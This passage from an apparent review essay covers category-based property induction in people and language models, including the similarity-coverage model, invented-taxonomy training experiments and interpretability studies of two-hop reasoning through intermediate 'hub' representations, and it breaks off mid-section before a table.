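With real social categories, coherence affects inference even when it doesn't explain the property being inferred. In *The importance of being coherent*, Patalano, Chin-Parker and Ross (2006) paired categories that people regard as coherent, such as feminists, with ones they don't, such as waiters. Participants learned that feminists prefer Coke to Pepsi and that waiters prefer Pepsi to Coke, then predicted what feminist supporters who were waiters would drink. Most predicted Coke. Nothing about feminism explains a taste for Coke, so people seem to have trusted the coherent category as a general basis for prediction. But they may just have expected feminists to be more alike than waiters, and the floridium experiment suggests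 that expecting a category's members to be alike is enough to encourage people to generalize.

### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction* (1990), proposed a formula for how strongly people project a property from some categories to another when they know nothing else about the property. It has two parts:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

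Similarity is how much the conclusion category resembles the closest premise category, where the premise categories are those already known to have the property. Coverage is how closely the premises resemble the members of the smallest familiar category that includes both the premises and the conclusion. It is calculated by averaging each member's similarity to its closest premise. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person.

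Suppose that there are only six kinds of animal, with these similarities (the numbers are made up):

| | Robin | Sparrow | Goose | Whale | Dog | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Similarity to sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Similarity to whale | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose we learn that robins have some unfamiliar enzyme and want to infer whether sparrows have it too. The similarity between robins and sparrows is 0.9. The smallest category that includes both is "bird", and robins cover the three birds with an average of (1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8. With α at 0.5, the strength of the inference is 0.85. For whales, the similarity is only 0.1, and the smallest shared category is "animal", which robins cover much less well, at 2.9/6 ≈ 0.48, so the strength is only 0.29.

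If the conclusion is about all animals, both parts of the formula reduce to coverage. With robins as the only premise, coverage is 0.48. Adding sparrows raises it only to 0.50, because sparrows resemble the same animals that robins do. Adding whales raises it to 0.68. This matches people's usual preference for varied evidence. In an experiment by López, participants who knew that lions had some property chose to test goats rather than leopards to find out whether all mammals had it.

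Varied evidence can also weaken an inference. If both robins and whales have the enzyme, the strength of the inference to sparrows is 0.79, compared with 0.85 from robins alone. The similarity is still 0.9, but including whales widens the relevant category from birds to animals. Osherson and colleagues found that people thought bees less likely to share a property of flies when told that orangutans had it too.

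The model also reproduces an error that people made with robins and ostriches. The inference from robins to all birds has a strength of 0.8, the coverage, while the inference from robins to geese has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. But whatever is true of all birds is true of geese, so the conclusion about geese cannot be less probable than the conclusion about all birds.

Only the coverage part of the formula needs a category to act as a hub, since the similarity part compares animals directly. The effects of coverage don't prove that people reason through categories, because other models produce many of the same effects without them. In a model Sloman proposed in 1993, a new property becomes linked to the features of the premise animals and spreads to any other animal that shares those features. His model also handles a case that coverage gets wrong. Foxes and rhinos cover the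 mammals better than foxes and deer do, but most people thought that foxes and deer gave the stronger reason to expect a property in weasels. On Sloman's account, rhinos add little because they share so few features with weasels.

Protopapas took a network of the type Rogers and McClelland had used, with a hidden layer but no built-in categories, and tested it on ten effects from the work of Osherson and colleagues, including the preference for varied evidence. The network reproduced most of them. Patterns in people's judgements are therefore not enough to show whether a hub produced them, and neither is a correct answer to a two-hop question.

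### What a label adds

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds infer properties from appearance or from category. An experimenter showed each child a tropical fish ("this fish stays underwater to breathe") and a dolphin ("this dolphin pops above the water to breathe"). She then showed the child a shark, which looked more like the dolphin than the tropical fish, called it a fish, and asked how it breathes. The study used 20 such sets of pictures, including squirrels that looked like rabbits and gold that looked like clay.

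The children followed the category 68 percent of the time, and adults, who answered harder questions about the same pictures, did so 86 percent of the time. Children who saw only the last picture, without hearing facts about the others, got 53 percent right, which is about chance, so they didn't already know the answers. Appearance still had some effect. When the experimenter called the shark a dolphin, so that label and appearance agreed, children chose the matching answer 88 percent of the time. But when the two conflicted, 37 percent of children consistently followed the label and none consistently followed appearance.

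To test whether the children were just matching words, Gelman and Markman tried different labels with the same or nearly the same meaning, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". Children still followed the category 63 percent of the time. In another version, the experimenter put a coloured dot on each of the first two pictures and asked which colour should go on the third. The category is irrelevant to that choice, and children followed it 57 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The two figures are close enough that word matching may explain part of the main result.

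Varying the property gives better evidence that the children were reasoning about kinds. When the questions asked about properties that depend on size or shape, such as whether the shark weighs 20 pounds like the tropical fish or 100 pounds like the dolphin, the children followed the category only 49 percent of the time. Four of the 20 children consistently went by appearance, four consistently went by category even though it was the wrong guide, and the other 12 had no clear pattern.

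Gelman and Coley (1990) found that even two-year-olds projected a property from one animal to another when both were called "bird", but not when both were described as "wet". In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, Gelman (1988) found that children's inferences also depended on the property. When told that an apple had pectin inside, children expected the same of other apples and, less often, of a banana. When told that it had a little scratch on it, they answered at random.

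A name can apparently make people expect shared properties before they know any. Coley, Medin and Atran compared American college students with the Itzaj Maya of the Guatemalan rainforest, who know far more about local plants and animals. Both groups confidently projected diseases up to the level of the species (from black vultures to all vultures, for example), but were much less confident about projecting them to all birds. The students had little experience to base this on, and Coley and colleagues suggested that they simply believed each species has its own anatomy and diseases. If so, the students' hub for "vulture" contained little more than a name and a general expectation about what kinds of properties vultures share. This would help explain why people favour some levels of a hierarchy even when correlated features alone would not lead them to.

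### Different properties need different categories

How strongly people generalise from one animal to another depends on the property in question, as Heit and Rubinstein (1994) found in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*. People more readily inferred that hawks had an anatomical property, such as a liver with two chambers, when they were told that chickens had it, which are also birds, than when they were told that tigers did. For a behavioural property, such as preferring to feed at night, they made the stronger inference from tigers, which hunt as hawks do.

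Brian Ross and Murphy found the same flexibility with food. A bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food. Participants preferred to reason from other breads about its biochemical properties, and from other breakfast foods about when or how people eat it.

No single measure of similarity can produce these results. This is a problem for both the similarity-coverage formula, which has only one, and the linear theory. In the networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, every new property spreads in the same way, so such a network would extend a two-chambered liver and a habit of feeding at night to the same animals.

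A more flexible learner could solve this in two ways. It could have separate hubs for "bird" and "predator", both reachable from "hawk", and use the question to choose between them. Or it could have a single representation of hawks, with different parts active for different questions. Either way, the question has to help direct the inference. Entity hubs have a similar requirement, because a model that has identified John Lennon still has to use the question to select his spouse or his birthplace.

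### When people don't use the category

If all animals have some property, then all mammals and all reptiles have it too, and the two inferences are equally certain. Yet Sloman (1998), in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree*, found that people rate the inference to mammals as stronger, apparently because mammals seem more like typical animals. People also prefer to infer a property of sparrows from birds than from animals, although both inferences are certain. In five experiments using properties that participants could not explain, they did not consistently apply a category's properties to its subcategories.

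Some folk classifications don't form a tidy hierarchy. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* cites a study of plant names in which people considered a scrub oak an oak, and an oak a kind of tree, but did not consider a scrub oak a tree. In a tidy hierarchy of hubs, by contrast, "sparrow" would lead to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", with every property of animals available at the end.

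The mistakes disappear if someone first reminds participants that all sparrows are animals. They must have known this already but failed to use it at the right moment. Two-hop failures in language models look much the same. However, some participants may have thought the question was how convincing the argument felt, not how likely the conclusion was, in which case they made no logical error.

People depart from the ideal in another way when they are unsure what category something belongs to. In 1994, Murphy and Ross showed participants sets of geometric shapes, each supposedly drawn by a different child, and asked them to predict a feature of a new drawing. Suppose that a square is 60 percent likely to be Peter's work and 40 percent likely to be Chris's. Half of Peter's drawings are green, as are 90 percent of Chris's. If colour doesn't depend on shape within either child's drawings, the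 probability that the square is green is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

If only 10 percent of Chris's drawings were green, the probability of green would fall to 0.34. But someone who decides that the square is probably Peter's, and then forgets about Chris, will say 0.5 in both cases. People generally did this. Changing the features of the less likely category didn't affect their predictions, but in later experiments, changing the features of the most likely category did.

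According to *Category-based predictions* (1996), people relied on one category even when the experimenters stressed the uncertainty. They sometimes used a second category if it was strongly associated with the feature they had to predict, but they went back to using one on the next question. In five experiments reported in *Reasoning with uncertain categories* (Murphy, Chen and Ross, 2012), most people used only the most likely category, but a minority consistently weighed all of them.

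Someone who considers only Peter is still reasoning through a hub, though crudely, because they settle on one category before making any prediction. A more serious challenge for the hub hypothesis is that people may not use the categories at all. When asked what colour a square is likely to be, they can look at all the squares, whoever drew them, and see which colour is most common. In *Feature-based versus category-based induction with uncertain categories*, Griffiths, Hayes and Newell describe earlier research in which people facing uncertain categories relied only on features. They set out to test two possible reasons, that the categories in those studies had little coherence and that participants did not have to learn them before making decisions. Both are plausible. A few dozen arbitrary drawings are easy to count, and a hub for Peter's drawings would be of little use because the category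 predicts nothing beyond the experiment.

### Conditions for a usable hub

What a learner practises also affects what it can infer later. In 1998, Takashi Yamauchi and Arthur Markman compared two ways of learning two categories of geometric figures. Each figure had four features (size, shape, colour and position), and one was usually atypical of its category, so no single feature was a perfect guide. One group saw complete figures and named the category. The other saw the category's name and three of the features, and filled in the fourth. People who filled in features learned what members of each category are typically like. People who named categories learned more about what distinguishes one category from the other, or about particular figures, which suggests that practice at naming can produce something closer to a detector than to a hub.

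Together with the work on correlated features, this suggests four conditions that could help any learner to form a hub it can use:

1. The hub has several features that predict one another.
2. The features share an explanation, or at least a label that marks their owner as one kind of thing.
3. The learner meets varied members, so that it can tell what they have in common from what is peculiar to a few of them.
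4. The learner practises inferring features from the category, as well as recognising the category from features.

These conditions come from studies of categories, mostly in people who already had thousands of concepts, so it takes some guesswork to apply them to a language model's representation of one person. For an individual, the equivalent of varied members would presumably be different kinds of facts in different contexts. The conditions still make the case of Russ and Hay easier to analyse. Hay had a label, and the model had practised both producing the name and inferring a birthplace from it. The other two conditions, related features and varied contexts, were missing.

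## Whether language models extend properties along categories

Researchers can choose at least part of a language model's training data, whereas they cannot control what people have learned before an experiment. This lets them test for inductive projection by training a model on the statement that robins have some new property, then checking whether it treats the property as more likely in sparrows than in whales.

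### Real animals and invented properties

In 2022, language models could infer properties from a category named in the prompt, but not reliably. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models with sentences such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly". A model passed if it gave "can fly" a higher probability here than when the wug was a penguin. On average, the models passed 68.9 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). A second test added another invented animal, so that a wug was a robin and a dax was a penguin, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each one flying. Accuracy fell to 59.2 percent when the sentence about the animal not in the conclusion came first, and to 47.2 percent when it came just before the conclusion. The models probably lost track of which invented word went with which animal, which is a different problem from lacking a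 hub for robins. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald) later found that examples and instructions in the prompt can help, though inconsistently.

Teaching the new property through training gave clearer results. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, first trained three small models to judge sentences such as "a cat has fur" true or false. They then trained each model briefly on a new fact, such as "a robin can dax". All three models extended daxing to other birds more than to animals outside the category, even when the outsiders were the ones whose representations most resembled the robin's. (Nothing ensured that these outsiders were as similar to robins as other birds were.)

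The same study tested six atypical animals, including dolphins and turtles, that share more listed properties with another category than with their own. New properties still spread mainly within the animal's own category. This is evidence against explaining the spread by the number of shared listed properties, but not against explaining it by similarity in general. Texts often call dolphins mammals, which might make the representations of "dolphin" and "mammal" more similar regardless of what dolphins look like.

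Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate category membership from similarity. They asked four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, thousands of questions such as whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. Half of the questions paired a category with a member and half with a non-member. They measured similarity partly from people's judgements of which object in a set of three was the odd one out. By that measure, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are.

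The models answered 79 to 85 percent of these questions correctly, so category membership mattered. But they were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two things were similar, both for members of the category and for non-members.

The researchers then used an algorithm to search the networks' representations for a part that determines whether one thing is treated as a kind of another, and that could be copied between questions with a predictable effect. For example, copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes". This worked 80 to 85 percent of the time on a balanced set of questions, but only 63 to 67 percent of the time on a harder set of dissimilar category members and similar non-members. When similarity was instead measured by the contexts in which words occur, the drop was only 3 to 5 percentage points.

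Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models entangle membership with similarity. Part of the drop may occur simply because a model that tends to get the harder questions wrong will still get them wrong after the copying. The larger limitation for the hub hypothesis is that they copied the relation between two words rather than the representation of "bird" itself.

Reclassifying an animal comes closer to that. If a model gets a cobra's properties from a hub for snakes, then moving the cobra to "dog" should make it bark. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 changes of this kind to Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and asked multiple-choice questions about the properties that ought to change:

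| Method | Gives the new category | Gives the new properties |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the new category | 98% | 23% |
| ROME, which edits the weights directly | 78% | 43% |
| A prompt to imagine the change | 100% | 47% |
| People imagining the change | not measured | 86% |

Guessing would give about 25 percent. Further training therefore taught the model to print "dog" after "a cobra is a kind of" without connecting cobras to what it had learned about dogs. This resembles the case of Hay, whose name the model could produce but not use. Llama 2 may still have had a hub for dogs, since the many facts about cobras in its earlier training could outweigh one new sentence. Consistent with this, ROME did slightly better with obscure members of a category than with typical ones (45 versus 40 percent).

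Experiments with real words can't show where the categories come from. People call robins and sparrows birds, mention them together, and describe them as having many of the same properties. Any of these could explain why a model extends a new property from one to the other, and nobody knows exactly how often each occurs in a typical model's training data. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to invent things that are absent from the training data and control which facts about them the model is given.

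### A tree of invented words

*Latent Taxonomies*, which Jan Sobotka and colleagues published in October 2026, did this by mixing facts about a small invented world, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", into ordinary training text. The world contains eight things with names like "bisder" and "ruper", which are the leaves of a binary tree with three levels of branching. Each of the seven branching points has two properties, and each thing inherits the six properties of the three branching points above it. Siblings, which split only at the last level, share all six properties, things that split one level earlier share four, and things on opposite sides of the tree share two.

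Shared properties are the only evidence of the tree in the invented text. The text never names the categories, and it doesn't mention siblings together more often than other pairs, because each block covers all eight things in random order.

The researchers took partly trained models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and continued their training for 10,000 steps. For the first 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 blocks of text in each step contained facts about the invented world, in 30 phrasings. Because these blocks were short, the invented facts made up only about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens.

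To measure projection, the researchers added a probe property that the text states for one thing but not for its sibling. For example, the text says that bisder chubbles bragely and never says whether ruper does. Each of the six things outside this pair has a control property of its own. A model that has learned the categories should give "ruper chubbles bragely" a higher probability than it gives to ruper having any of the control properties. The induction advantage measures the difference:

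induction advantage = average over sentence frames of [ log *p*(*P* | *E*) − (1/6) Σ log *p*(*C*ᵢ | *E*) ]

Here *E* is the target (ruper), *P* is the probe property, and *C*₁ to *C*₆ are the controls. Suppose a model gives the probe a probability of 0.02 and each control 0.005. With natural logarithms, the advantage is ln(0.02/0.005) = ln 4 ≈ 1.4. If the categories made no difference, the advantage would be around zero.

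The researchers averaged over 12 sentence frames, 10 of which were not in the training text. They also supplied the verb and compared only the adverbs that followed it, which all had the same number of tokens, so that no property had an advantage because it was shorter.

Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion both assigned the highest probability to facts from their training text, the next highest to the sibling's property, and the lowest to properties from other categories. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between the sibling's property and those from other categories disappeared.

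This comparison is the most informative result in the study. The researchers also assigned the invented words to new places in the tree for each of three runs, so accidental resemblances between names can't explain the effect. The shared properties must have caused the probe to spread, and next-token training was enough to produce the spread.

The tree also appeared in the models' internal representations. The researchers took the pattern for each of the eight things from a middle layer and used an algorithm that groups similar patterns into pairs, then the pairs into fours. This recovered the correct tree exactly for OLMo 2 and almost exactly for Pythia, but not for either model before it had read the invented facts. The algorithm always produces a tree of this shape, so only the positions of the things count as evidence. Eight things can be arranged on such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect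 match by luck is unlikely. Each published tree comes from a single run, but across all three runs the average similarity between two things' patterns also rose with the number of levels they shared, as the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

Models trained on more ordinary text before the invented facts generally had a larger induction advantage. Earlier knowledge therefore seems to help a model form new categories, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the earlier training mattered.

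More surprisingly, larger models tended to show a smaller advantage with the same invented data, both in Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1 to 7 billion). The researchers suspect that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the things. Larger Pythia models did memorise faster, and they projected less over the first 1,000 steps.

Another possible explanation is that the larger models were drawing the better conclusion. In the invented world, seven of the eight things each have one property that nothing else has, and the text repeats this at every step. A good learner could infer that such properties belong to individuals, much as four-year-olds did after hearing that different breeds of dog do different jobs. It could also learn from the thousands of repetitions that never mention ruper chubbling bragely. A weak induction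 advantage might then reflect a better grasp of the statistics. Stating the probe only a few times, without the controls, would better test whether large models are worse at forming categories. Developers also usually train larger models on more data, while this experiment held the data fixed.

The models lost both the invented facts and the projection within a few hundred steps after the facts stopped appearing at step 5,000. Real text about birds never stops in this way, but a hub for something that appears in only one part of the training data might fade. The density of the facts also matters. In runs with much larger batches, which reduced the invented text to about 0.1 percent of the total, the results came out in the same order but developed more slowly. When the facts were spread more thinly over the steps, models in preliminary runs failed even to memorise them.

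Previously learned categories also interfered with new ones. The researchers trained models on one tree, then on a second that used the same names but grouped them differently and gave them new shared properties. Projection along the old tree faded, but projection along the new tree stayed weaker than in models that had learned only the new tree.

A further experiment comes closest to silent inference because it introduced the probe in the prompt instead of the training text. The researchers trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters on the shared properties alone, then gave them a prompt that listed which thing had the probe and which things had the controls. After several repetitions of the list, the models gave the target its sibling's property with a higher probability than the controls. Since the property first appeared in the prompt, the weights could not already have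 contained this conclusion. While processing the prompt, the models must have combined the property with what they had learned about the categories in training.

The prompt could also override the training. When it listed shared properties that implied a different grouping, the models came to follow that grouping with more repetitions.

### How the text describes a category

The invented world has no exceptions, and every sentence about it is a plain statement of fact. Real text also describes exceptions, such as broken airplanes and small moose. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied whether such variety helps a model use what it knows about a category flexibly.

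One example is that airplanes are fast. A flexible model should give "fast" the highest probability after a phrase about airplanes with strong engines, a lower and roughly equal probability after "airplanes" and "red airplanes", less after airplanes with broken engines, and the least after "slow airplanes". The pass rate is how often the model gets the order right in the four comparisons between neighbouring cases. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

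To control the training data, they trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on about 2.1 million samples, mostly simple children's stories. At every hundredth sample, they inserted a story about one of two invented categories, valins (who are poor) and pezzdens (which are fast). Some versions of the training text only repeated these rules. Others described individual members, exceptions, or circumstances that made the property more or less likely to apply, and one version mixed all of these.

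The mixture had the highest pass rate, at 51 percent. Repetition alone was 3.9 percentage points lower, individual members alone 6 points lower, and exceptions alone 10.4 points lower. The model trained on repetition kept the feature in 90 percent of comparisons where the context was irrelevant, but raised its probability in only 3 percent where the context was favourable. The model trained on stories about circumstances kept the feature in 35 percent and raised its probability in 62 percent. A model apparently needs some text that establishes the rule and some that shows what the rule depends on.

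These results deserve some caution. The best overall pass rate is about what guessing would give, although individual comparisons range from almost always right to almost always wrong. The margins of error reflect variation between saved stages of training, not between separate runs. No model could reliably tell a weakened association from a contradicted one, and pass rates on this test were 1 to 13 percent. The wording may be partly responsible, because "slow" and "fast" often occur together and "slow airplanes are" may therefore make "fast" more likely.

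Mun and colleagues also tested 199 real pairs, such as lemons and yellow, in Pythia and OLMo 3 models with 14 million to 32 billion parameters. Pairs that the training data more often stated as bare rules tended to have lower pass rates, but the correlations were at most 0.14 in magnitude and none was statistically significant. Larger Pythia models were better at keeping a feature in irrelevant contexts (up from 71 to about 95 percent) but worse in favourable ones (down from 82 to about 50 percent).

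The experiment's main limitation as a test of the hub hypothesis is that valins and pezzdens have only one feature each. A hub would save no links, so there is little reason to expect one. The experiment is better evidence about what makes a single spoke flexible, and it suggests that showing a fact in circumstances that change whether it applies helps more than rewording it.

### Similarity without a hub

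The spread of properties in *Latent Taxonomies* does not require a hub. Bisder and ruper share six properties, so training should make their patterns similar. A new property of one will then spread to the other, as it does in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. The network need not represent the pair as a category, or use that representation to answer. Sloman's feature-based model of human induction works in much the same way.

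Similar patterns might still contain a hub. The patterns for bisder and ruper may have a large common part, which carries the six shared properties, and a small part that identifies the individual. The common part could then be a hub spread over many units. Researchers could test this by replacing the common part with another category's and checking whether all the properties that distinguish the two categories change together. *Latent Taxonomies* reports no such test.

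Another useful test would introduce a ninth thing by giving two of its properties and check whether the model infers the rest, as the worker who sorts bleggs does. The existing tests all start from a familiar name, so they show that properties can be read from a thing's pattern, but not that a few properties are enough to find the category.

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) intervened on what the members of a word class have in common. They trained small networks on an invented language with 250 words in five classes, where a word from class M is always followed by one from class N, and a word from class P by one from class Q. They then averaged the input patterns of all 50 M words and inserted the resulting pattern, which belonged to no word, into sentences. Even early in training, the networks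 predicted an N word after it. As the researchers gradually moved the pattern from the M average towards the P average, the predictions shifted smoothly from N words to Q words.

The networks had therefore learned a region of possible patterns for each class, and they used it for a pattern they had never encountered. This is better evidence of a category than similarity alone, because the researchers changed the representation and observed the effect. But the class falls short of a hub, because being an M word implies only that an N word comes next.

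Results from the same networks partly support the idea that memorisation weakens categories in larger models. The researchers trained the two larger networks for 500,000 steps, or about 4,000 passes through the same 8,000 sentences. By the end, the largest network gave N words a very low probability after the average M pattern, though it still did fairly well with real M words. Yet this network was also the quickest to form the classes, by step 300, whereas the larger Pythia models projected less from the start. The data may explain this difference. Each pair of M and N words occurs at most once in the invented language's training text, so memorising pairs helps little at first, whereas the facts about bisder and its neighbours recur at every step.

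Even if the models did form category hubs, they would not need two lookups in sequence to project a property. If the probe spread to ruper during training, the model only has to read it from ruper's pattern when asked. In the prompt version, the model has to connect ruper with bisder while it answers, but it could find the name in the prompt with the most similar pattern and copy that name's property. Matching by similarity would not find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, because Hay's pattern need not resemble Russ's.

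## How a two-hop question passes through the layers

Completing the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two lookups, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes it correctly without writing out any intermediate steps.

If the model reaches the answer through a hub for Texas, that hub has to appear early enough in the forward pass to leave layers for finding the capital. It also has to take a form those later layers can use, and that form should be the same whether the cue was Dallas, Houston or "the Lone Star State". Researchers have looked for such intermediate steps in trained models since about 2024, and know more about when these steps appear than about whether they always take the same form.

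### Finding Texas inside the network

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Claude's feed-forward networks (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). It imitates their output using 30 million artificial units, only a few of which are active at a time. (Interpretability researchers call these units features, but not in the sense that feathers and wings are features.) The team worked out what a unit stands for from the texts that activate it. For example, one of the units for "capital" responds to phrases with that meaning in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian.

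Researchers traced the circuit behind an answer by calculating how much each active unit contributed to later ones, dropping the weak connections and grouping units with related meanings. In the resulting diagram for the Dallas sentence, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers tested it by changing Claude's internal state. When they suppressed the Dallas units, the Texas units weakened and the model named other state capitals, but suppressing the "capital" units left the Texas units largely unchanged.

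In the most informative test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the units that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas units and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so some part of the network must find the capital of whichever state the model currently represents.

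The swap is also evidence that the model represents states in a shared form, because a California pattern taken from a prompt about Oakland worked in a sentence about Dallas. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these places fit less naturally into the circuit. These tests covered only capitals, but if the Texas pattern is a hub, replacing it should also change the model's answers about the state's governor or largest city.

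The model also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers pushed the units well away from their usual levels. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, also found both kinds of processing. The models computed the bridge on the way to the answer for some two-hop questions and left no detectable trace of it for others. Direct processing dominated when adding roughly the same list of numbers to each subject's initial representation would lead to its answer.

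Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that a model can reason through an intermediate concept, but not how often it does.

### Strong first hops and weak second hops

An earlier study tried to measure how often this happens using the logit lens, a simple way of reading intermediate layers as words. A network multiplies its last layer's output by a matrix that gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, as if it were the last. A high score for "Stevie" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" suggests that the model has identified Stevie Wonder.

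*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* applied this to 45,595 questions of 52 types, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It tested the first hop by checking whether "Stevie" scored higher when the question mentioned "Superstition" than when it mentioned another song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, the score was higher 71 percent of the time in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, compared with 50 percent by chance.

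For the second hop, the researchers calculated how nudging the internal state in the direction that raises the score for "Stevie" would change the model's predictions about the singer's mother. If the model was using the bridge, these should become more like its predictions for "the mother of Stevie Wonder". This happened in 64 percent of cases in the smallest model, 65 percent in the middle one and 61 percent in the largest. Unlike first-hop performance, second-hop performance did not improve with model size.

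The averages combine question types with very different results. For questions that identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second-hop figure was above 80 percent in all three models.

The weak second hop may partly reflect the measurement. The nudge makes the internal state more like one that outputs "Stevie", which may not help the second hop if Balesni and colleagues are right about the mismatch between outputs and inputs. The first-hop figure for the smallest model also peaked in its last layer, when no layers remained to use the bridge. The logit lens seems better at detecting whether a model is ready to output a name than whether it can reason from that name.

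### Bridges that arrive too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined the timing of the two hops using Patchscopes, a method in which the model interprets one of its own internal states. The researchers copy the state into a second prompt, a technique known as patching. This prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder that the copied state replaces. The model then continues the text. If it writes "John Lennon", the state contained Lennon in a form the model could use.

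They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each of six models, they removed questions that the model could answer with part of the question missing, such as "the spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they looked for Lennon at the word "Imagine" and for Yoko Ono at the last word. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable:

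| Model | Layers in total | Bridge, when the model was right | Bridge, when the model was wrong | Answer, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer on average. These averages leave out many questions because Patchscopes detected the bridge in only 41 to 78 percent of cases.

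The bridge also has to get from "Imagine" to the last word, where the model produces its answer. The researchers blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. Using this and two other methods, they detected information moving between the positions in 71 to 97 percent of cases, mostly in the middle layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the model it examined. The bridge had a high probability at the first relation by layer 5, and the answer's probability rose at the second relation after layer 5.

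Biran and colleagues proposed that many wrong answers occur because the model identifies the bridge only after the layers that hold the second fact. The timings in the table support this only weakly. The bridge appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, but by just 0.2 layers in one of those four, and slightly earlier in the other two.

Back-patching provides better evidence. It copies the state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then runs the rest of the network again. A bridge entity that the model identified late can then be processed by the earlier layers. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching could correct 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers.

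That range is best read as an upper limit, because a question counted as corrected if any choice of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer network offers 496 choices. Back-patching also gives the model more layers in which to finish the first hop, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the second fact was stored too early. Still, these models had both facts, and for many questions another pass through some of their layers was enough to combine them.

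### Several candidates at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found signs that the model considers several bridges, rather than settling on one as assumed so far. Their example question asks for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. The middle layers might score "yellow" highest, followed by "brown" and "green", and the last layer would then rank the letters y, b and g in the same order.

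They tested this with 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, such as what the country's calling code is. Using the logit lens, they read the scores of 117 countries from a middle layer of four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They then fitted a simple equation for each type of question:

answer scores = *Q* × country scores

The matrix *Q* depends on the property but not on the celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the equation explained on average more than half of the variation in the final scores. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, it explained 86 percent. On average, the countries' scores in the middle layers also predicted the final answer better than the scores of the possible answers in those same layers did.

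This is roughly what a hub would produce. Once the model has represented Italy, it should reach the same calling code no matter whom the question is about. In the equation, every candidate country contributes to the answer, whereas most people in Murphy and Ross's experiments considered only the most likely category. The equation explained more than 30 percent of the variation even for invented people, whose birthplaces the models could not have learned.

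But Shalev and colleagues did not change any internal states, so the countries may not have caused the answers. An Italian-sounding name could separately raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and to a lesser degree those of "Spain" and "Madrid". The countries and their capitals would then rank in the same order even if the model didn't use the country to find the capital. Using invented names doesn't rule this out, because they can sound Italian too.

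### When the answer appears before the bridge

With only one bridge, a two-hop question is a limited test of whether hops follow the order of the layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. They studied two models, Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J, and began with questions for which a model got both the full question and every separate fact right. They looked for the first bridge at the question's subject and for the answer at the last token. These are the average layers at which each first became readable:

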